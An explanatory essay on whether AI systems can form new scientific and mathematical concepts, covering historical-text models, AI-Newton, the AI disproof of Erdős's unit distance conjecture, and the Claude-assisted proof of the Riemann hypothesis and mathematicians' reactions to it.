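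### Leading a model towards quantum physics

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to Hassabis's test. According to Zhang, Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to lead it to quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once generated the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets. Most of the time it failed, and its output imitated the phrasing of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

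The one good answer is hard to interpret. Newton had proposed that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books often discussed his theory. Einstein's idea was also more specific. He proposed that each packet has an energy

E = hν,

where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. This explains why brighter light of the same colour frees more electrons without giving each one more energy. A model would have to reach this formula, or something equivalent, to repeat Einstein's discovery. Luo and colleagues also report that the conversational version of Hla's GPT-1900 learned from answers that modern language models had written freely, so some modern physics may have come in that way.

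In the gravity test, Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about an accelerating lift. This supplied the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model could not come up with, so a success would have shown only that the model could develop the idea once given it.

### What a failure would show

These failures are little evidence about the leading models of 2026, because the historical models are so weak. GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on school science, so we wouldn't expect it to discover quantum mechanics. The science test is slightly unfair because its questions are in modern English, but Talkie also does badly on questions about the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6 for knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

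One reason is the poor quality of the training text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Another reason is that Talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English, while Einstein and Max Planck published mainly in German, so a physicist in 1911 who read only English would also have struggled to discover general relativity.

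Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would allow a fairer test, but it would still be far behind a modern model with further training on difficult problems. Researchers could also train a model of the same size on modern text and see whether it can use relativity after reading about it. If it can't, the historical model's failure to discover the theory isn't evidence about discovery in particular.

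A success would be much more informative, provided the researchers could rule out leakage. Wolf has suggested a test that avoids the problem of size. Researchers would give a current model a topic on which there has just been a discovery it cannot know about, and see whether it asks the right questions. But hints of a discovery often appear in print before the discovery itself, as happened with the Google co-scientist and the phage tails.

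Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write Python programs after seeing a few examples. The models sometimes succeeded, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing the plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of reversing an operation, but the rest of the code came from the examples.

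### A model of orbits that did not find gravity

A second kind of test gives a model data instead of texts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took their main example from astronomy. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately, but he could not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton explained it with a force,

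F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The same law also explains the tides and the fall of an apple.

In the experiment on simulated solar systems that Djajadikerta described, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the planets' coordinates at regular intervals. It learned to predict the planets' later positions, as Kepler could, even in solar systems it had not seen. They wanted to know whether it had also formed a concept like Newton's force.

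Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe, in which they give a model a little data on a new task and see how it fills in the rest. Someone who understands Newton's law needs only a few measurements of force to work out the others. After they trained the model further on a small set of correct forces, its predictions of other forces were poor. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits some numbers, to find what law the predictions followed. The formulas made no physical sense and changed with the data.

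The probe can also test for a concept without one correct answer for each case. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, train the model on some examples and look at its answers for others. After repeating this many times, they calculate two numbers:

R = how often two sequences that lead to the same position get the same answer

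D = how often two sequences that lead to different positions get different answers.

A model that tracked positions perfectly would have an R of 1 and a D of about 0.5, since two random labels differ half the time. A model that always answered 0 would also have an R of 1, but a D of 0. The Othello models tended to group positions by their legal next moves. That is enough to predict a legal move, but two positions can allow the same moves and still have different pieces on the board.

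These results are good evidence that a model can predict well without forming the concept that explains its data, but weaker evidence about what a language-model agent could discover. The orbit model had no way to write down a formula and test it, and its training did not favour a single law over many local rules. The small network trained on clock arithmetic learned a general method, so transformers can do this under some conditions.

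The task may also have been harder than it looks. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but takes more force to move, so its path hardly depends on its mass. Representing a planet's mass would therefore do little to help a model that only predicts paths, even though the force depends on that mass. This cannot explain all of the errors, because a planet's mass stays the same throughout its orbit.

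### From BACON to AI-Newton

Programs that search directly for formulas have had more success with known laws. In the late 1970s Pat Langley, a student of Herbert Simon's, began work on BACON, a program that looked for laws in tables of numbers. It calculated the ratio of two quantities if they rose together, and their product if one rose as the other fell. If a quantity stayed constant, BACON reported a law.

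Suppose three planets have these distances from their sun (D) and take these times to go around it (P), in convenient units.

| D | P | D ÷ P | D² ÷ P | D³ ÷ P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON calculates D ÷ P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D and gets D² ÷ P. That rises as D ÷ P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³ ÷ P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

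A later version of BACON could also invent a property of an object. Given the currents that several batteries produced in several wires, it assigned each wire a number that stayed the same whichever battery was connected. Physicists call this number the wire's conductance.

BACON's users had already chosen which quantities to put in its data table. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Scientists Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (2022) describes decades of work in which researchers arranged clean data so that programs like this would find textbook laws. More recent programs have found previously unknown relationships in real data, such as how turbulence affects the atmosphere.

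Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, applied the approach to a large part of mechanics. Their program, AI-Newton, receives positions and times, with some random error, from 46 simulated experiments on balls, springs and slopes, and has to define quantities such as mass and energy for itself. It can do algebra and calculate rates of change, so it defines velocity as the rate at which position changes. It defines a ball's mass by how far the ball stretches a spring when hung from it. A ball that stretches the spring by 6 centimetres has three times the mass of one that stretches it by 2 centimetres.

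AI-Newton found that when balls collide, the total of mv² stays constant, where m is a ball's mass and v is its speed. (Physicists put a factor of ½ in front.) This law fails for a ball on a spring, which keeps speeding up and slowing down, so the program searched for a simple term that would make the total constant again. It found kx², where k is the spring's stiffness and x is how far it has stretched.

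Suppose a ball of mass m = 1 kilogram starts at rest on a spring of stiffness k = 4 newtons per metre, stretched by x = 0.5 metres. At first, mv² is 0 and kx² is 1. When the stretch is 0.3 metres, the ball's speed v is 0.8 metres per second, so mv² is 0.64 and kx² is 0.36. The total is 1 both times. AI-Newton added similar terms for gravity and arrived at the conservation of energy. In up to 1,200 attempts, it formed an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law.

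The added terms represent potential energy, which is a real example of a concept that a program formed and reused. But Fang and colleagues overstate their result when they say that AI-Newton had no prior physical knowledge. They generated its data from Newton's laws, told it which objects were balls and which were springs, and gave it a ready-made category for properties that depend only on an object. People had to discover that these categories were useful.

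AI-Newton also found a second definition of mass, based on how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. The two definitions correspond to gravitational and inertial mass. The program detected that they always gave the same number and kept only one. Discarding duplicates keeps the search small, but Einstein treated the equality of these two masses as a clue to a new theory of gravity.

### Criteria that people set in advance

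Criteria set beforehand are especially useful because it is easy to change the standard after seeing what an AI system has done. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) suggests two. The first is an original prediction of an important and fundamentally new phenomenon, which a laboratory then confirms. The second, which would be more conclusive, is a new conceptual idea that people can understand once it is explained and can build on.

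AI has met a weaker version of the first test. Inc. Russia reported that Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, a Polish company, had used AI to develop a way of joining carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from between them. The AI system combined several steps that chemists often carry out separately, and took half an hour to plan 384 experiments for a robotic laboratory. Most of the reactions worked poorly until chemists noticed that some of the ingredients were incompatible. The final method produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The proposal was new and it worked, but it improved a method rather than predicting a fundamentally new phenomenon.

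Hassabis wanted to see several examples of invention, such as new physics, a conjecture that mathematicians find deeply meaningful, or a game as elegant as Go. The physics criterion is the closest to being met. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes a result about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. The physicist Andrew Strominger had chosen the problem because people understood it well enough to state it clearly, so the models answered a question within an existing framework.

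In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a new approach to quantum gravity after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. If it is right, it would be a much bigger change to physics. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that one physicist pointed out problems the AI had introduced and that another critic called the work a publicity stunt. Even if the theory succeeds, it will be hard to say how much of it came from the model. RAND predicted this kind of dispute over credit in its commentary.

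The nearest example in games is Cameron Browne's program Ludi, which is much older than today's language models. In 2007 it invented Yavalath by recombining the rules of existing board games. A player wins by getting four pieces in a row, but loses by getting three in a row first. A publisher later sold the game, and people still play it, though it has far less depth and a far smaller following than Go.

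Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit study, thinks AI has made a conceptual advance in mathematics. According to Zhang, he was talking about the May 2026 disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture, in which he thought AI had introduced some small new abstractions while also combining ideas from the existing literature. That is some progress towards RAND's second criterion, but it is far from an idea like natural selection.

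A participant in the online discussion about angular momentum set a higher standard, saying it would be impressive if a language model had been the first to come up with one of the standard notions of curvature. One such notion comes from Carl Friedrich Gauss, who found a way to measure how curved a surface is without leaving it. Riemann extended the idea to the spaces that Einstein later used. A new and useful definition would not meet this standard, because a short program can list definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q". A list of 100 properties gives 9,900 such definitions, and a few of them might be useful. No language model has met the standard, though a concept from 2026 would not have had time to meet it.

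## New ideas and known techniques in the AI mathematics of 2026

The Erdős conjecture that Mullainathan had in mind is about distances between points, and mathematicians understand its disproof better than most AI results. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) rewrote the proof in a few pages and traced its ingredients through earlier work. Each of the nine mathematicians also added a separate assessment. They agree about what the OpenAI model did but differ about how original it was.

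### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair belongs to two points.

Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance within the grid and then shrinking the grid until that distance was one. For example, two grid points are √65 apart if one is a steps across and b steps up from the other, where a² + b² = 65. Both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4² equal 65, and changing the order and the signs gives 16 solutions. In a very large grid, most points therefore have 16 neighbours at this distance, which makes about 8n pairs.

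The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both of these primes split into two factors in the Gaussian integers. These are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, so each one corresponds to a point of the grid. In this system

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)

13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a point at the right distance from zero:

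(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i.

Including the prime 17, which also splits, adds another two-way choice. The squared distance becomes 1,105, and each point has 32 neighbours.

But the distance is also longer, so the grid needs more points. Including 17 multiplies the number of points needed by about 17, and including the next such prime, 29, by about 29. Each prime only doubles the number of neighbours, so each doubling requires a larger increase in points than the last. Erdős's grids have about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, and the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows.

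Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He expected the number of pairs to stay below n^1.001, or n to any other fixed power above 1, once n was large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number of pairs is at most about n^(4/3), and in the next four decades nobody improved the exponent in either the upper or the lower bound.

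### Keeping the primes and enlarging the number system

The Gaussian integers are part of a number field, which mathematicians make by adding the solutions of an equation such as x² = −1 to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field measures how much larger it is than the fractions. The field of the Gaussian integers has degree 2, and a prime can split into at most two factors there. In a field of degree 2f, a prime can split into as many as f pairs of factors.

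Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed field. The OpenAI model instead used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger fields, where a single prime can supply as many choices as the proof needs, so the trade-off no longer has to get worse.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that raising f by one multiplies the number of points by 100 and the number of neighbours of a typical point by 2. After f steps there are n = 100^f points, with about 2^f neighbours each. Since 2 is about 100^0.15, a typical point has about n^0.15 neighbours, and there are about n^1.15 pairs. The exponent stays at about 1.15 however large n becomes, which Erdős thought impossible.

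The proof turns numbers from these large fields into points on a plane. Each number has f coordinates, and each coordinate is a point on a plane. The proof takes all the points of a regular pattern whose coordinates lie within a fixed distance of the centre, then keeps only one coordinate of each point. In the kind of field that the model used, a number that has size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a point therefore moves it by one unit in every plane, and usually keeps its coordinates within the fixed distance.

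The remaining task is to find enough numbers of size 1. In a large field, a prime splits into ideals, which multiply like numbers but do not always correspond to a single number. Ideals fall into h classes. If each of the f pairs of ideals offers k + 1 choices, there are (k + 1)^f combinations, so some class contains at least (k + 1)^f ÷ h of them. Comparing the combinations within that class produces that many numbers of size 1.

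This would fail if h grew too quickly. But Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that there are infinite sequences of fields, called class field towers, in which h is at most r^(2f) for a fixed number r. The number of unit steps is then at least

((k + 1) ÷ r²)^f,

and anyone can make the fraction as large as necessary by choosing a large k. Alon and colleagues give an example that uses the prime 101 and has r = 510,510. It proves that the exponent can be about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised it to about 1.014.

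### Which parts of the proof were new

Most of the ingredients had already been published. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes for a different purpose. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the proof requires. Hendrik Lenstra and others had used towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. Mathematicians had also counted numbers of size 1 in a fixed field, but nobody had let the degree of the field grow in order to find unit distances.

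The disproof is therefore a fairly pure recombination, since it transfers a known method to a subject where nobody had used it. But no series of small improvements led to the transfer. Sawin explains that the obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to try another fixed field. The calculation then gives almost exactly what Erdős got, so there is no sign that the choice of field matters and no reason to try a sequence of fields.

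Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow but found the idea frightening because such calculations are hard to follow and often yield no result.

In its reasoning, the model wrote that the best arrangements can always be made from algebraic numbers, perhaps of enormous degree. It then suggested that the degree was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar, who read the reasoning, noticed that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample and went quickly through a wide range of ideas. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the details methodically.

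The model's version was more complicated than necessary. It used many primes once each, which required carefully balancing the number of primes against the size of r. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that using a single prime many times was enough.

OpenAI (2026) reports that the model was general-purpose and that the company had tried it on a collection of Erdős problems. In Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), a reader points out that the prompt asked the model to settle the conjecture either way. If so, the prompt did not reveal that the conjecture was false, which was one of the most useful things to know. The post's author, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch, adds that the critic Gary Marcus still considers the result AI-assisted.

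### How nine mathematicians assessed the disproof

| Mathematician | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Noga Alon | An outstanding achievement that uses sophisticated tools cleverly |
| Thomas Bloom | A natural but far from trivial generalisation of Erdős's grid |
| Timothy Gowers | A milestone, though an expert would have needed few hints to find it |
| Daniel Litt | A short, clever argument of a kind that seldom settles a well-known problem |
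| Will Sawin | Hard to find, because trying other fixed fields gives no encouragement |
| Arul Shankar | An original and ingenious idea that the model carried through |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Unsurprising once finished, but intimidating to attempt |
| Victor Wang | A reminder of the power of growing degree, which had precedents elsewhere |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | A beautiful application that the right experts would have found if they had looked |

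According to Bloom, a mathematician who found this proof had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough about class field towers to see that existing theory would complete the proof. If one mathematician in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. This is how a combination can look natural afterwards and still go unnoticed for decades.

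Wood thinks that experts like those who wrote the remarks could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's. She adds that without the model's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble them or tell them to look for one. Her claim is compatible with Shankar's, because the experts she imagines already know which direction to work in and which subject to use, whereas the model had to choose both.

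Whether the idea counts as original depends on how much credit one gives for that choice. Thagard and Simonton would give a lot, since they think most of the difficulty of discovery is in finding the right combination. Wolf would probably give less, because the model answered a question that Erdős had already asked. Wood also warns that a published success does not show how often models have claimed proofs that were wrong.

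### Counting the hints an expert would need

Gowers first heard about the result on a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he expected a proof to require a major new idea.

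To make this difference more precise, Gowers describes a measure of difficulty that he has discussed with colleagues at Cambridge. It is based on the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the cost is

2^k + t.

The formula includes 2^k because an expert without hints could try every sequence of k bits. Suppose trying a hint takes an hour. An expert who would need a million hours alone might need 500 hours with a good 10-bit hint and 50 hours with a good 20-bit hint. Adding 2^k to each gives totals of 1,000,001, 1,524 and 1,048,626, so the proof's difficulty is the smallest, 1,524. Longer hints save the expert time, but they quickly come to take too long to guess, for the same reason that long expressions took so long to find in the earlier search examples.

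For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. This hint would be worth one bit if a proof and a disproof seemed equally likely. Most experts thought a disproof very unlikely, so Gowers thinks the hint should be worth more. If they had given a disproof a 1 in 32 chance, for example, the hint would be worth log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

Gowers thinks a second general-purpose hint would get an expert well into the proof, because anyone who views the grid as Gaussian integers will naturally try other number systems. Sawin suggested the third hint, to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. The expert might need a few more, but Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short.

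Gowers compares it with a related problem, in which Erdős asked how few different distances n points can have between them. A square grid of n points has about n/√(log n) different distances. In 2011 Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved that every arrangement has at least about n/log n, which nearly settles the question. Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed many more hints to find their proof, because it involved several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

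Gowers calls this wild speculation, but Computational Complexity gives better evidence that Guth and Katz's methods were new. Before their proof, other mathematicians had pointed out that existing techniques could not get much beyond n^(8/9). For a million points, that is about 215,000 distances, compared with a million for the ideal exponent of 1. The unit distance disproof faced no similar barrier, since published theory was enough to complete it.

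Gasarch would have liked to see whether an AI system could find Guth and Katz's proof, but the proof is already in the training data. The test would still work on a model trained only on text written before the proof, but existing models of this kind are not good enough at mathematics.

The measure has two weaknesses as a test for new concepts. Gowers chose the hints after he had seen the solution, when it is easy to leave out the wrong turns. A hint can also be short because the concept it describes can be stated briefly. "Treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent" is only a few words long, but it was one of the hardest steps in Einstein's work. The measure would count that step as difficult only with the correction for surprise, which nobody can reliably calculate.

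### What people did with the technique

The disproof did well at first by the standard of reuse. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that people adapted the core technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture. This is good evidence that the proof contains more than an isolated counterexample, since a long one specific to its own problem would have been hard to adapt.

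Sawin tried to extend the technique to the number of distinct distances and to unit distances in three-dimensional space, but found serious obstacles in both cases. In the first, each small prime improves the result by a factor only slightly more than 1, so the improvement from all the primes together is too small to make up for the increasing size of the fields.

Bloom thinks the disproof taught mathematicians something about geometry, namely that deep number theory is more relevant to arrangements of points than anyone suspected. But he finds no powerful new geometric tools in it, and a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed some. In Fanelli's terms, the disproof has made it easier to apply one way of thinking from number theory to geometry, but it is not yet clear for how many problems.

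### The October results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 groups of problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. The prompt told the model to find a full solution even if the problem was open.

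One result concerns multiplying square matrices, which are n-by-n tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Over several decades, mathematicians had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and the model reduced it to 2.25. Doubling n now multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 before and 8 with the schoolbook method. The new method is not yet useful in practice because it is faster only for enormous matrices. Another manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

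These results show how well a model can solve problems that people have already stated, but less about whether it can find problems worth stating, because OpenAI chose the list. Litt had drawn this contrast in May between a mathematician, who follows a personal interest and tries to understand a few questions deeply, and the most productive AI systems, which work through whole lists and solve some fraction of the problems. In October, that fraction was roughly one in eleven.

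The most celebrated result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one of the few for which OpenAI used more than a single prompt. Both this and the full Riemann hypothesis are about the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1 it is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values of s, including complex numbers. The places where the function is zero determine how far the prime numbers stray from the formula that predicts how many there are. If θ is the upper limit of the real parts of these zeros, the error for primes below x grows roughly like x^θ.

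The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero relevant to the primes has a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states only that none of these zeros has a real part above some fixed limit below 1. Before October, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰. If the limit were 0.9, for example, the error in estimating that number would be around 10⁹⁰. Under the Riemann hypothesis, it would be around 10⁵⁰.

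The mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that proving even the weaker statement was a colossal shock. Yet researchers who studied OpenAI's 199-page paper found many familiar ideas in it. Keating said people had toyed with these ideas but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. Bloom gave a similar account of the unit distance disproof, although this result was far more important. If Keating is right, known ideas in number theory could be used to prove much more than most mathematicians had assumed.

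### Counterexamples and proofs

Gowers's relief in May depended on the difference between finding a counterexample and finding a proof. Other AI results seemed to fit this distinction. In July, for instance, Levent Alpöge posted a Claude-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

By December this pattern no longer held. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

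So AI's success does not come mainly from being good at finding counterexamples. Gowers had allowed for this, because he expected that models would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they looked. The count is less informative about concepts, because it treats a problem solved by a clever combination of existing ideas the same as one that requires a new theory, and because papers can only mention problems that someone has already posed.

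### What Alpöge chose and what Claude contributed

Alpöge helped prepare an AI result on the zeta function before he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The paper names Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

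Alpöge had been planning for this problem since he was a student and steered the work towards the right setting, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), which quotes his four-page note. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a core idea of the proof is to adapt methods from the Weil conjectures to the whole numbers. These conjectures include a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. André Weil proved this version for curves in the 1940s, and mathematicians have hoped since then to extend his argument to the whole numbers.

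Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary way to prove many of Weil's results. To limit the number N of points on a curve, he constructed a polynomial that is zero at all of them, and zero many times over at each. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times at each point, then

N × m ≤ D.

A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have a zero of multiplicity ten at no more than 100 points. A timeline in Alpöge's note begins on 6 October with a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions than the Riemann hypothesis.

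This method is hard to use with whole numbers because they have no obvious equivalent of being zero many times over. Alpöge credits Claude with the step that got around this, a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in the chain partly takes the place of the repeated zeros. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude suggested making the chain about √X lifts long, where X is the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to limit. If X is a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts.

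OpenAI's model did something similar with the unit distance problem. Both models took a known construction and let its size grow with the problem. The parts were familiar to specialists, but how far the models extended them was surprising. Tsimerman's explanation for the unit distance result may apply here too. He thought AI systems might have an edge because they can keep working in difficult territory without being overwhelmed.

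The condition that the prompt not supply the idea is harder to apply to this proof. Alpöge chose the analogy with the Weil conjectures, which was already a well-known hope. The chain of lifts appears to have come from Claude. Alpöge admits that he has a limited command of some of the mathematics, so he is less likely to have suggested the chain without realising it. Still, most of what outsiders know about who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that developed Claude.

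### From 17 million lines to six pages

When Alpöge released the proof, he joked that an attempt to write it out in ordinary language had run to more than 250,000 pages. Many news reports repeated the figure, and he later apologised for the joke, IBTimes Australia reports.

The Lean version was still far too long for anyone to read. In the days after the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, who helped check it, told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what the proof was. James Maynard thought it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. Keating's first impression was that it used completely different ingredients from the quasi-Riemann proof.

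Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Two projects, with extensive help from AI, produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages in ordinary mathematical language. A group in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to translate the proof and give it a clearer logical structure, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*.

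Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the basic argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One of the main ideas is to construct objects that are divisible by a very high power of a number but cannot be very large. These properties conflict. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576, so proving that it is smaller than 1,048,576 proves that it is zero. Divisibility plays the role that repeated zeros play in Stepanov's argument.

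On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which she wrote with help from ChatGPT. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes its main result, the fourth-power criterion. Holtz defines a weighted sum over certain primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³, which is roughly the gap to the next fourth power. For j = 10, this weight is 4,000 and the gap is 4,641.

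She then proves that if the total stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A single zero in the wrong place would make the sum swing so widely that the total would eventually exceed the limit. Checking the fourth powers is enough to detect these swings. This part of the argument uses only results known before 20 November.

Holtz's six pages show clearly why the question would be settled if the total stays below the limit. They leave out the proof that it does, which is the hardest and probably most original part of the argument. For that part, a reader still has to rely on the Lean proof and its long chain of theta lifts.

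### Whether the Riemann proof builds new theory

Understanding AI quotes Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that people valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. This is a useful standard because he set it before the proof existed.

Rubinstein's account suggests that the proof meets the second half of this standard. Number theorists already knew of many links between elliptic curves and theta functions, but nobody had used them to control the primes in this way. There is much less evidence that the proof contains a new type of mathematics. The accounts so far describe the proof in terms that specialists already know, and none identifies a new definition that others have begun to use independently of the proof.

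Such a definition may still emerge, since a long proof can hide a good concept. If the chain of theta lifts turns out to be the first example of a general method, mathematicians will probably name the method and define it without mentioning the Riemann hypothesis. Galois's groups changed in a similar way when people began to study them for their own sake.

On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math extended the method to the zeta functions of two large families of number fields, again in Lean. Its proof assumes three results from the literature. One of the families consists of CM fields, the type that OpenAI's model used to disprove the unit distance conjecture. This is an early sign of reuse, but a modest one, because the functions are closely related to those in the original proof. A result in a different subject would be stronger evidence that the original proof contains a new concept.

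Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, they can compare the two proofs to see whether a person needed new theory where Claude extended existing techniques. That could help distinguish what the problem requires from what each prover happened to use.

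### Solving problems and understanding them

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, the real goal is understanding, and solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

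Famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis became valuable because people who worked on them usually developed new tools and asked new questions, even when they failed to find a solution. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* recalls William Thurston's 1994 argument that mathematicians should measure success by whether their work helps people think more clearly, not by how many theorems they produce. If a machine can solve a problem without producing new tools or questions, the number of solved problems stops being a good measure of progress.

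Many mathematicians shared this concern about the Riemann proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several responses. Maksym Radziwiłł said the object of mathematics is to ask why, and the proof did not answer that at all. Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. According to The New Indian Express, Tao appreciated the progress but compared it to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits but leaves the landscape barren.

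Before the gloomier reactions appeared, Alpöge had said that he expected others to simplify the proof massively, perhaps immediately, and that he saw it as a dawn for science more than an end. He was right about the speed, since Holtz's note came less than two weeks after the 17 million lines. AI did much of the shortening and explaining. Maynard found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, but he thinks it could rank among the highest achievements in mathematics once people understand it.

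This answers part of the medallists' objection, because a solution that nobody understands at first can still lead to understanding. But it took many specialists to understand this one proof, and they worked on it because the problem was the most famous in mathematics. Specialists are unlikely to give the same attention to all 372 groups of results from October. In a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao warned that proofs could arrive faster than people can review and absorb them.

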